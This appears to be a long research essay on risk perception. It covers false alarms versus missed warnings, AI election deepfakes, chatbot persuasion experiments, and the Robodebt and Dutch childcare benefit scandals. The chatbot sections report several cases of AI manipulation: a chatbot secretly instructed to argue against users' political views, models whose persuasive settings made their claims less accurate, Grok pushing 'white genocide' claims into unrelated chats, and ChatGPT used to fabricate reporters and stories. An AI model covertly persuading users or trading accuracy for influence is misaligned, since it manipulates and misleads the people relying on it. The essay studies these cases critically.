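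Public priorities may differ from death counts even when people know roughly which risks kill more people. *Priorities for Preventive Action* (Friedman 2014) and the article it accompanies report a survey in which about 3,000 Americans compared 100 life-threatening risks in pairs. Their ranking of the risks by deaths correlated 0.82 with the true figures. But this knowledge explained much less about which risks they wanted the government to tackle than their views on whether the victims deserved protection and whether the risk was the government's business.

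Friedman's result favours Slovic's side of the argument with Sunstein, since it traces much of the gap to values. It doesn't show that those values are good. The view that smokers deserve less protection than victims of terrorism is a moral judgement that others can dispute.

### What governments spend money on

In 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked about 75 of its managers and specialists to rank 31 environmental problems by the risk that remained under existing controls. Separate groups considered cancer, other illnesses, damage to nature, and economic losses such as harm to crops. They ignored how hard each problem would be to fix and whether people had accepted the risk voluntarily.

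The cancer group in EPA's *Comparative Risk Project* (1987) ranked radon in houses and workers' exposure to chemicals joint first. Hazardous waste sites ranked lower, yet in 1987 the agency was spending several billion dollars on waste cleanup and only several million on indoor air pollution and climate change. Its programmes were closer to opinion polls than to its staff's ranking. The polls found high public concern about chemical waste and low concern about indoor air and global warming.

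Public alarm was only part of the reason. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, pointed out that about a dozen separate laws set the agency's duties, often by different standards, and left it little freedom to move money to larger risks. Public pressure may have shaped those laws. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, also named bureaucratic habits and poor data as obstacles.

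The ranking was a matter of judgement. The staff were confident that the second problem on the list was worse than the thirteenth, but not that it was worse than the third. They also accepted that some low-ranked problems might be small because the agency was spending money on them. Because the list ranked only the risk that remained, it cannot show what would happen if the spending stopped. The year-2000 bug is hard to judge for the same reason.

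When setting budgets, it is more useful to know how much risk another dollar would remove. *Reducing Risk* (1990), a report by EPA's outside scientific advisers, recommended concentrating on the problems where action could reduce risk the most. Americans were then spending about $100 billion a year on environmental protection.

In 1995, Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected published cost estimates for 587 life-saving measures and divided the net cost of each by the years of life it would save. The median was $42,000 per year of life saved. It was $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. At those medians, a dollar spent on medical care saved about 150 times as much life as a dollar spent on controlling toxic substances.

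The method accounts for some of that gap. Tengs and colleagues discounted future benefits by 5% a year, so a year of life saved in 20 years counts for only 38% of one saved now. This lowers the measured benefit of rules against carcinogens, which take decades to prevent a death. The study also counted only years of life, which leaves out non-fatal illness and damage to wildlife. Together these choices might explain a several-fold difference, but hardly a factor of 150.

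In a follow-up, Tengs and John Graham calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would prevent about 60,000 more American deaths a year. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objected that most of the environmental measures in the calculation had never taken effect, so cutting environmental regulation would have saved few of those people. The medians show that officials considered some very expensive ways of saving lives, but they don't show how much the country wasted on them.

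### Counting false alarms

Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act on serious warnings before the proof is complete, often say that it leads to many false alarms. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to count these in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk was not real.

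American officials have sometimes acted against risks that appear to have been small. In 1971 they had farmers plant extra maize to guard against a crop disease, which did little damage when it returned. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. American regulators also approved no new uses of radiation to kill germs in food for about 20 years, although the food was safe to eat.

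The fourth case was the swine flu campaign of 1976, when the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came. About 40 million people had the injection. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, struck about one in 100,000 to 200,000 of them, compared with fewer than one in a million other people. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, still doubt that the decision was wrong given what scientists knew at the time. They list their verdict on every case:

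| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, radon in houses, ozone depletion |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones, breast implants, modified crops |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power, Three Mile Island |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Alar on apples, nitrites in meat |
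| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin, swine flu |

The critics were clearly careless in compiling their list, since it included radon and the ozone layer. But the figure of four false alarms in 88 cases, or about 5%, depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the count would be 36. Adding the 11 alarms that led to no regulation would bring it to 47, or 53%. That is an upper limit, because some of those hazards may be real.

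The strictest requirement in the definition is that a regulator acted. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism frightened many British parents and lowered vaccination rates. Most people would call that a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner leave it out because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. Their test suits a study of regulation, but it excludes alarms that cause harm through the public's own choices.

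The results also depend on Hansen and Tickner's own judgements. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that they called some highly uncertain risks "real" without any demonstrated harm, for example by treating cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Their verdict on breast implants also looks too favourable to those who raised the alarm. American regulators restricted silicone implants in 1992, and an expert panel found in 1999 that they did not cause the immune diseases women had feared. On nuclear power, Hansen and Tickner argue that critics of the alarm ignored waste and cost, but do not weigh these against the deaths from coal burned in place of uranium. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try.

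### False alarms against missed warnings

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few compared with missed warnings. Their chapter is part of a European Environment Agency project whose two volumes contain 34 case studies. According to the agency's *More or less precaution?*, only five of these describe precautionary action. Most of the others describe late responses to early warnings, including warnings about leaded petrol.

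The two lists don't show how often warnings prove true or false, however, because neither began with all the warnings that scientists had issued. The editors chose most of their cases because people had ignored a warning, while the 88 came from writers looking for overreactions. A fair test would collect every serious warning from some past period, regardless of what happened next, and check each one decades later. The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to this in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), which followed up 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971. He found many true warnings and many false ones, but he began with warnings that had already attracted publicity, so he missed those that nobody noticed.

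Even a reliable rate wouldn't settle how cautious to be, because some errors do far more harm than others. The swine flu campaign cost the government roughly $200 million, including lawsuits, and caused some deaths. Americans probably lost hundreds of millions of IQ points because warnings about leaded petrol were ignored. If those two cases were typical, governments should accept many false alarms to avoid one missed warning. But the closure of Germany's reactors shows that an excessive response can also kill thousands, so the large expected harm from missing a warning doesn't justify every precaution.

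The European cases suggest that warnings get a quick response when the illness is rare, because its cause is easier to trace than that of heart attacks from coal smoke or lost IQ points from leaded petrol. Regulators acted promptly on the drug diethylstilboestrol, on vinyl chloride (used to make plastic) and on the pesticide DBCP. In each case, they acted after four to seven people were found to have a very rare cancer or, for DBCP, a low sperm count.

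### The limits of counting deaths

Most of these comparisons treat all deaths alike. If a murder victim loses three times as many years of life as the average person who dies of one of the 15 causes, weighting deaths by years lost cuts the over-representation ratio for homicide from 43 to about 15. Caring more about early deaths is reasonable, and it may influence people's answers in surveys. The economists Hakes and Viscusi cite earlier work in which people's beliefs about a cause of death depended strongly on how many years of life it takes and whether it threatens their own age group. Death counts also leave out nearly all of the harm lead does to children.

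News coverage has purposes besides reflecting mortality. A report on a murder may help to catch the killer, and a report on terrorism may matter because of a war that follows. Our World in Data says that a newspaper with coverage in proportion to deaths would be dull and soon go out of business. When a hazard's share of coverage is much larger or smaller than its share of deaths, that is therefore a reason to look more closely at how it is covered, especially when, as with heart disease, readers could do something about the risk.

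The ratio doesn't work at all for new hazards. Before a hazard has killed anyone, its share of deaths is zero, so a single article makes its ratio infinite. By that measure, nothing was more over-reported in the United States in January 2020 than the new coronavirus, which had no known American victims at the time but killed about 350,000 Americans by the end of the year.

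## AI-made fakes in elections

At the start of 2024, AI-made election fakes were a new hazard that had barely had time to do harm. More than two billion people voted that year, so researchers could soon compare the fears with what happened. The best-known fakes were deepfakes, which are AI-made images, recordings or videos of real people saying or doing things they never did.

### The alarm before the 2024 votes

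Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023) reported that many experts thought a rise in misinformation was nearly certain, and repeated estimates that AI could soon produce 99% or more of the information online. It said that warnings about AI's threat to human survival had overshadowed this nearer danger. Two days before Slovakia's election that September, a fake recording spread in which an opposition leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party came second, and foreign journalists treated the episode as a preview of AI fakes in later elections.

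In January 2024 the World Economic Forum, which organises the Davos meetings, published a survey of about 1,500 experts and officials. They ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war. The same month, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact, a New Orleans street magician had made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who hired him received a $6 million fine.

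In an April 2024 poll by Elon University, 78% of American adults expected some abuse of AI to affect the outcome of the presidential election. Within three weeks of the New Hampshire calls, the US communications regulator ruled that unsolicited robocalls with cloned voices were illegal. About 20 states had laws on political deepfakes by the end of 2024. The American Prospect (2026) points out that most such laws only require campaigns to disclose their use of AI.

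### What researchers counted

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's worldwide database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They judged whether the maker of each item meant to deceive anyone and, for the deceptive items, estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor.

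Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases of AI use in elections that they studied. A Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI-made presenters to avoid reprisals from their government. Each of the 39 deceptive fakes would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. In India, somebody cut the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, which tracked false stories about the US election, found such "cheap fakes", made without AI, seven times as often as AI-made content.

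WIRED could list only the fakes that somebody had noticed, which leaves out convincing ones and anything sent in private messages. The cost of making one fake without AI is a poor guide to mass production, because a few hundred dollars per video is trivial for one but a lot for ten thousand. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that spreading false content is the hard part, and that AI does not make it cheaper. They did not measure whether any of the fakes changed a vote.

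An early study by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, found AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections that had taken place since January 2023 or were due in 2024, according to King's College London. The institute later confirmed 16 viral cases during the UK general election and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections combined. The institute's study of the US presidential election found far more viral fakes, though still a moderate number, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The institute told a British parliamentary committee that AI had not changed results because there was little AI-made content compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and because the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them.

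Part of the evidence was that candidates had rarely lost elections they were expected to win. But polls often miss by two or three points, so this test would not reveal a fake that moved 1% of voters. The lead author, Sam Stockwell, told UKTN (2024) that researchers urgently needed better access to social media companies' data. Without it, they could count fakes but had little idea who had seen them.

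Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued before these elections that fears of AI making misinformation more plentiful, polished and personal were overblown. They said false stories were already plentiful and most people don't read them because they don't want them, so additional stories mostly compete for the attention of the same small audience. This is supported by a study of Twitter during the 2016 US election, in which 1% of users accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news sources. Polish matters less than it seems because people could already edit pictures, and the Oxford Internet Institute notes in its summary of the paper that high quality can make a fake look less authentic. Personalised messages have limited effects because most recipients ignore them.

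Most of this evidence was about messages that people read or watch. It could not show what would happen when a machine argued back.

### Chatbots that argue

In late 2024 Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that three rounds of messages raised support for that candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. About a third of the effect remained a month later. Political advertising usually shifts votes by less than one point. In a Massachusetts trial about legalising psychedelic drugs, on which voters probably had weaker opinions, the shift was more than 10 points.

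*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Conversations with the models changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by AI, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month in the conversations that were followed up. Giving the model information about the user added less than half a point on average. Instructing it to supply information worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. The settings that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

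For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions, and paid them to prepare for about eight hours. AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI sent 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since had coaching. Five to ten months later, AI's initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, and the human persuaders' shift had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

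In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The kinds of conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. A chatbot might therefore affect an election more by getting sympathisers to vote than by converting opponents, although voting takes more effort than signing a petition.

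### Persuasion in ordinary use

The researchers had paid all these people to talk with a persuasive chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unaltered chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

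Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). A single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 point and the open conversation by about 21. The 1-point figure is uncertain, with a range from −1.6 to 3.7.

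The chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the participants in the hidden-persuasion group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Even then, 40% never saw it mentioned. The mentions were also brief, and people whose earlier conversations had given the chatbot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded. Participants still rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

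Politics is also rare in ordinary chatbot conversations. In the last week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

A small effect could still matter if one company had enough users. If a quarter of voters used the same chatbot and it moved 1% of them from one candidate to the other, 0.25% of all voters would switch. The gap between the candidates would change by 0.5 points, because each switch takes a vote from one and gives it to the other. Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about 0.2 points. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a heated election than on basic income, an issue they chose because opinions on it should be easy to move. But the effect could also be larger than they found, because their instruction was deliberately mild and a company could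 train its model to persuade.

### The 2026 midterms

AI material became far more common in the next American campaign. Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle (Deck 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That implies the 2024 total was under about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the 2026 ads. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, noted that no federal law regulated them.

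The alarm also returned in 2026. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) noted that people had expected 2024 to be the "first AI election" and repeated the warning. Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) described the threat as though it had arrived.

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, detected and stopped it. The case weakens the argument that AI helps people make false content but not spread it, because the operatives used it to get real publications to distribute their stories.

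The Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. This is weak evidence about the ads, since Talarico might have won by more without them, and a national swing against one party can hide a small effect of ads in its favour. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still listed AI's effectiveness as an open question after the vote. AI may have mattered more as an issue. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats win.

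### Why the fear was so strong

Election fakes are easy to picture, and anyone can play the recording of the fake Biden call, so the availability heuristic probably made such fakes seem common. The call also had high signal value, although nobody has shown that it kept any voters at home. PolitiFact says it stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The World Economic Forum's ranking measured how worried experts were, but journalists could cite it as a finding about the danger itself, so it probably contributed to an availability cascade.

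Many people also thought elections were already under attack, after Russian interference in 2016 and false claims of fraud in 2020. Douglas and Wildavsky's theory of blame also fits, because people could blame deepfakes on different groups, such as foreign governments, technology companies and the other party. That may be why the fear crossed party lines. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, about four in ten Republicans and as many Democrats said campaigns would use AI mostly for bad purposes. The fear has also outlasted two fairly quiet elections, and AI harm to politics ranks third among Americans' fears in the 2026 Chapman survey.

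Another cause is the third-person effect, the belief that media influence other people more than oneself. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named it in 1983. In one of his examples, from the Second World War, Japanese planes dropped leaflets on Iwo Jima urging the black soldiers in an American unit not to risk their lives for white men. Commanders withdrew the unit the next day, although Davison found no sign that the leaflets had affected the soldiers.

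Sacha Altay and Alberto Acerbi tested the idea in surveys of about 1,200 people in Britain and the United States, published in 2023. The strongest predictor of seeing misinformation as dangerous was the belief that other people, especially distant strangers, were easier to fool than oneself. This is only a correlation, and people who already think misinformation is everywhere might conclude that others are gullible. People in the Elon poll were also less confident in other voters' ability to spot fakes than in their own.

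The chatbot trials suggest that people are wrong to think that only others are fooled. In the experiments with debaters, whether participants felt the persuader had lied had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

### False alarm, early alarm or wrong mechanism

The prediction that deepfakes would swing the 2024 elections looks like a false alarm. Prevention might explain some of the apparent lack of effect, as with the year-2000 bug. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. But other tools were available, older methods were cheap, and most state laws only required disclosure. In 2026 campaigns used AI openly and widely, again without an obvious effect on results. Prevention is therefore unlikely to be the main reason, though small effects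 could have gone unnoticed in both years.

People warned early on that machines would learn to change people's minds, and machines now can. Whether this will affect elections depends on how many people have long political conversations with chatbots, and so far few seem to.

On present evidence, much of the fear was about the wrong mechanism. Requiring labels on fake videos does not stop a company from quietly changing its chatbot's instructions. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball. Users noticed quickly because the behavior was so clumsy. A subtler change would be harder to spot, though the basic income trial suggests it would also persuade fewer people.

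Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, thinks the greater danger is a slow loss of trust in institutions. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports a related worry that voters will start to doubt what is real. Politicians can exploit such doubt by calling genuine evidence fake. In experiments by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, doing so helped politicians accused in written reports but not those caught on video. This is some evidence for the danger, but it does not show that AI has made it worse. Alarm about AI fakes could itself reduce trust in democracy, a harm that the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* also considers.

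A large field trial during a real campaign would show whether chatbots change votes. A simple trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-percentage-point shift in an evenly split vote, far more than the 2,566 who completed the final survey in the basic income trial. Only the chatbot companies have that many users readily available. American records show who voted but not for whom, so an effect on turnout would be easier to test than an effect on vote choice. The petition experiments suggest the effect on turnout may also be larger.

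Companies could also publish how often users discuss elections. If the share rose from 0.5% to several per cent by 2028, the large effects in the paid trials would matter much more. Velez and colleagues propose that outsiders regularly send chatbots the same questions and look for changes in the answers, since hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. To test whether fakes erode trust in real footage, researchers could ask the same people every year to judge genuine recordings. If belief in those recordings fell faster where fakes were common than where they were rare, fakes would be doing harm even if they changed no votes.

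## Automated welfare decisions, a documented harm with late attention

Automated welfare decisions, unlike election fakes, did measurable harm before they caused much alarm. Governments in Australia and the Netherlands used software to look for benefit overpayments and wrongly demanded money from several hundred thousand people. Some lived with the debts for years before their government admitted a mistake.

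### Robodebt

Centrelink, Australia's benefits office, adjusts unemployment benefit according to what a person earns each fortnight, so claimants report their earnings every two weeks. From July 2015 the government compared these reports with tax records, which often gave only a total for the year. The software divided that total evenly across the fortnights, a method officials called income averaging. If the average was higher than the earnings a person had reported, they had to explain the difference. Anyone who did not was given a debt, known as a robodebt.

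Suppose a shop keeps a casual worker on its books all year but gives her shifts in only 13 of the 26 fortnights, paying $2,000 each time (Australian dollars throughout this case). In the other 13 she earns nothing, reports nothing and correctly receives the full benefit, about $528 a fortnight in 2016. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Under the 2016 rules, the first $104 of fortnightly earnings did not affect the benefit, the next $150 reduced it by 50 cents in the dollar, and the rest reduced it by 60 cents. Earnings of $1,000 therefore cut the benefit by $75 plus $447.60, or $522.60. Applying that cut to the 13 fortnights when she received the benefit produces a supposed overpayment of $6,793.80, almost all the benefit she received, although she owes nothing.

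Averaging also understates what she earned while working, but that error doesn't offset the first because she claimed no benefit then. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who studied the scheme for a later inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

The department had previously done most of the checking when it found a discrepancy. Richard Glenn, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, said in a report quoted in The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) that the new system shifted this fact-finding to the individual. Some debts went back to 2010–11, and many people no longer had their payslips. Others could not respond because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

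Federal Court judge Beach (2026) reported in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about $4,100 each. It had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by cutting their benefits and taking their tax refunds.

Beach also referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts. A suicide rarely has a single cause, and the settlement asks bereaved relatives to show only that a debt materially contributed to the death. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry of 2022–23, found that officials had sometimes reviewed individual cases after a suicide. Osborne reported in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* that these reviews never led to a proper examination of the whole scheme.

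The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began, when lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might conflict with the law, which required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would not change. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected.

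The government moved the checks online in July 2016, and by the end of that year the scheme faced heavy public criticism. *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) gave the reported error rate as 20%, or about 4,000 of the 20,000 notices Centrelink sent each week. That figure greatly understated the problem, since no debt based on averaging alone had a legal basis. The government nevertheless continued the practice until November 2019.

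In 2020 the government agreed to refund or cancel the debts, a package worth more than $1.8 billion according to SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*. A court approved a further $112 million in 2021, or about $300 for each person who had paid. The judge doubted that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021).

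The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. The documents led to a new settlement with up to $475 million in compensation, which Beach approved in June 2026. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people are due to share it. Most claimants can choose a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or try to prove larger losses. The last payments are due in July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

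### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays working parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks their claims afterwards. In 2013 journalists revealed that a Bulgarian gang had defrauded the benefits system of about €4 million, and politicians demanded tougher checks. The office began using a risk model the same year.

Developers trained the model on past applications that officials had marked correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a score from 0 to 1, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model adjusted its scoring as new results came in. Until 2018, one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

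Amnesty International argued in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that such a model can create a feedback loop. If officials check foreign parents more often, they find more mistakes among them, and the model learns to give foreign parents higher scores, which leads to still more checks. The training data also made no clear distinction between fraud and a missing signature, so the model could learn to pick out people who struggled with forms. Officials received no explanation for a high score.

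A check could do serious harm because the office interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare bill were entitled to nothing. Suppose a year's care cost €15,000, the benefit covered €14,000, and a mother could prove she had paid only €800 of the remaining €1,000. A proportionate rule would have cut her benefit by about €190, but the office would have demanded all €14,000 back. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this interpretation until October 2019.

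Officials could also record that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence. That label usually ruled out a manageable repayment plan, so a family that had misplaced a receipt could be treated like fraudsters.

A special team, rather than the model, selected some of the victims by investigating whole childcare agencies it suspected of fraud. In 2014 the team stopped the benefits of roughly 300 families who used a single agency. It is unclear how many of the other victims the model selected.

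By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the official progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026). But sources closely involved in assessing the claims told a Dutch newspaper that officials had wrongly accepted at least 20,000 of these parents, according to *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (Hart van Nederland, 2026). If the sources are right, the true number is nearer 24,000.

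The amount wrongly reclaimed is harder to determine than in Australia. Individual demands often ran to tens of thousands of euros. Compensation reached €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, but it is a poor measure of the losses, because every recognised parent receives at least €30,000 and about 60% received exactly that.

Parents lost jobs, homes and marriages. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 2,000 children of victims whom the authorities had taken into care. It compared their families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had made such measures more likely, so not all these removals can be blamed on it. Even so, these children experienced both the wrongful debts and the removals, as the government acknowledged in 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026). In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to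 the children of one victim, according to parliamentary questions from Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million, partly for its discriminatory use of nationality in the risk model.

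Repairing the harm has cost far more than the compensation itself. The operation had cost €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government expected a total of €11.6 billion, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official answers to parliament. By October 2026 the government no longer expected to meet its target of finishing by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that a year's delay would cost about €200 million more.

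### The gap between warning and action

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Software in use from | July 2015 | 2013 |
| First warning | Late 2014, government lawyers | 2014, a lawyer acting for parents |
| Wide news coverage | Around January 2017 | September 2018 |
| Main practice ended | November 2019 | October 2019 |
| From warning to coverage | About 2 years | About 4 years |
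| From coverage to end | Almost 3 years | About 1 year |

Attention came late in both countries, but in Australia the bigger problem was that the government ignored criticism for almost three years, even though the press was covering Robodebt heavily within six months of the move online. In the Netherlands, press coverage was slow to arrive. The Dutch ombudsman published a critical report on the treatment of 232 families in August 2017, thirteen months before the story became national news. The public learned about the risk model even later, mainly from the data protection authority's report of July 2020, seven years after the office began using it.

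The victims were scattered and had little power. Each letter looked like a private dispute over paperwork, and many people assumed they had made a mistake. There was no single disaster for reporters to cover. Pro Bono Australia reported that many people asked a 2017 Australian Senate inquiry to withhold their names, and that its chair thought they felt intimidated.

Benefit recipients had some reason to fear criticising Robodebt publicly. After one woman did so in a newspaper, the government gave a journalist details of her benefit history. The Royal Commission found that the minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Tudge rejected that finding.

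As with leaded petrol, the people responsible for the harm also held much of the evidence. Dutch parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. In March 2017 a lawyer at the tax office, Sandra Palmen, advised her superiors that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her memo became public only in October 2020. She is now the minister in charge of compensation. In Australia, the Royal Commission concluded that officials had deceived the Commonwealth Ombudsman during his 2017 investigation. His office's statement at the time, *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017), blamed poor planning, testing and communication, and ministers could use his report to defend the scheme.

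A competing alarm about benefit fraud also helps to explain the attenuation, or muting, of the risk. Morrison promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the Australian government expected the wider package of checks to save $1.7 billion over five years. Dutch politicians were reacting to the €4 million Bulgarian fraud. Cheating was an easier story to tell than a faulty calculation, and fear of fraud made people who complained about a debt look like suspects.

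### A similar fault found in 2025

Australian officials have since made a related mistake. In April 2022 a new law gave them discretion over whether to cancel the benefits of people who repeatedly missed job-search requirements, but nobody changed the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that 964 people had lost their benefits unlawfully before officials stopped the cancellations in July 2024.

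Unlawful suspensions, which stop payments temporarily, may have affected many more people. In October 2026 the government invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation over them, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). Software may not have caused all the suspensions.

Robodebt has also made Australians quicker to object. In November 2026 the government paused letters warning employers about unpaid pension contributions after critics compared them to Robodebt (Tse, 2026, *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations*). The resemblance may be superficial, but officials reacted much faster than they had in 2017.

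### Whether these were AI harms

One objection is that AI had little to do with these cases. Robodebt relied on a simple division that a clerk could have done by hand. Ministers ignored legal advice, and Dutch officials and judges chose to interpret a law harshly. On this view, calling the cases AI harms blames a machine for decisions that people made, and may help those people escape responsibility.

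The objection is right about responsibility but underestimates what automation did. Centrelink had been checking about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand, and with the new system it sent out that many notices in a week. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* also argues that automation changed how the department established facts and what quality of information it would accept. Staff could have averaged people's incomes by hand, but doing so for 433,000 people in four years would have taken far more money and created many more chances for somebody to object.

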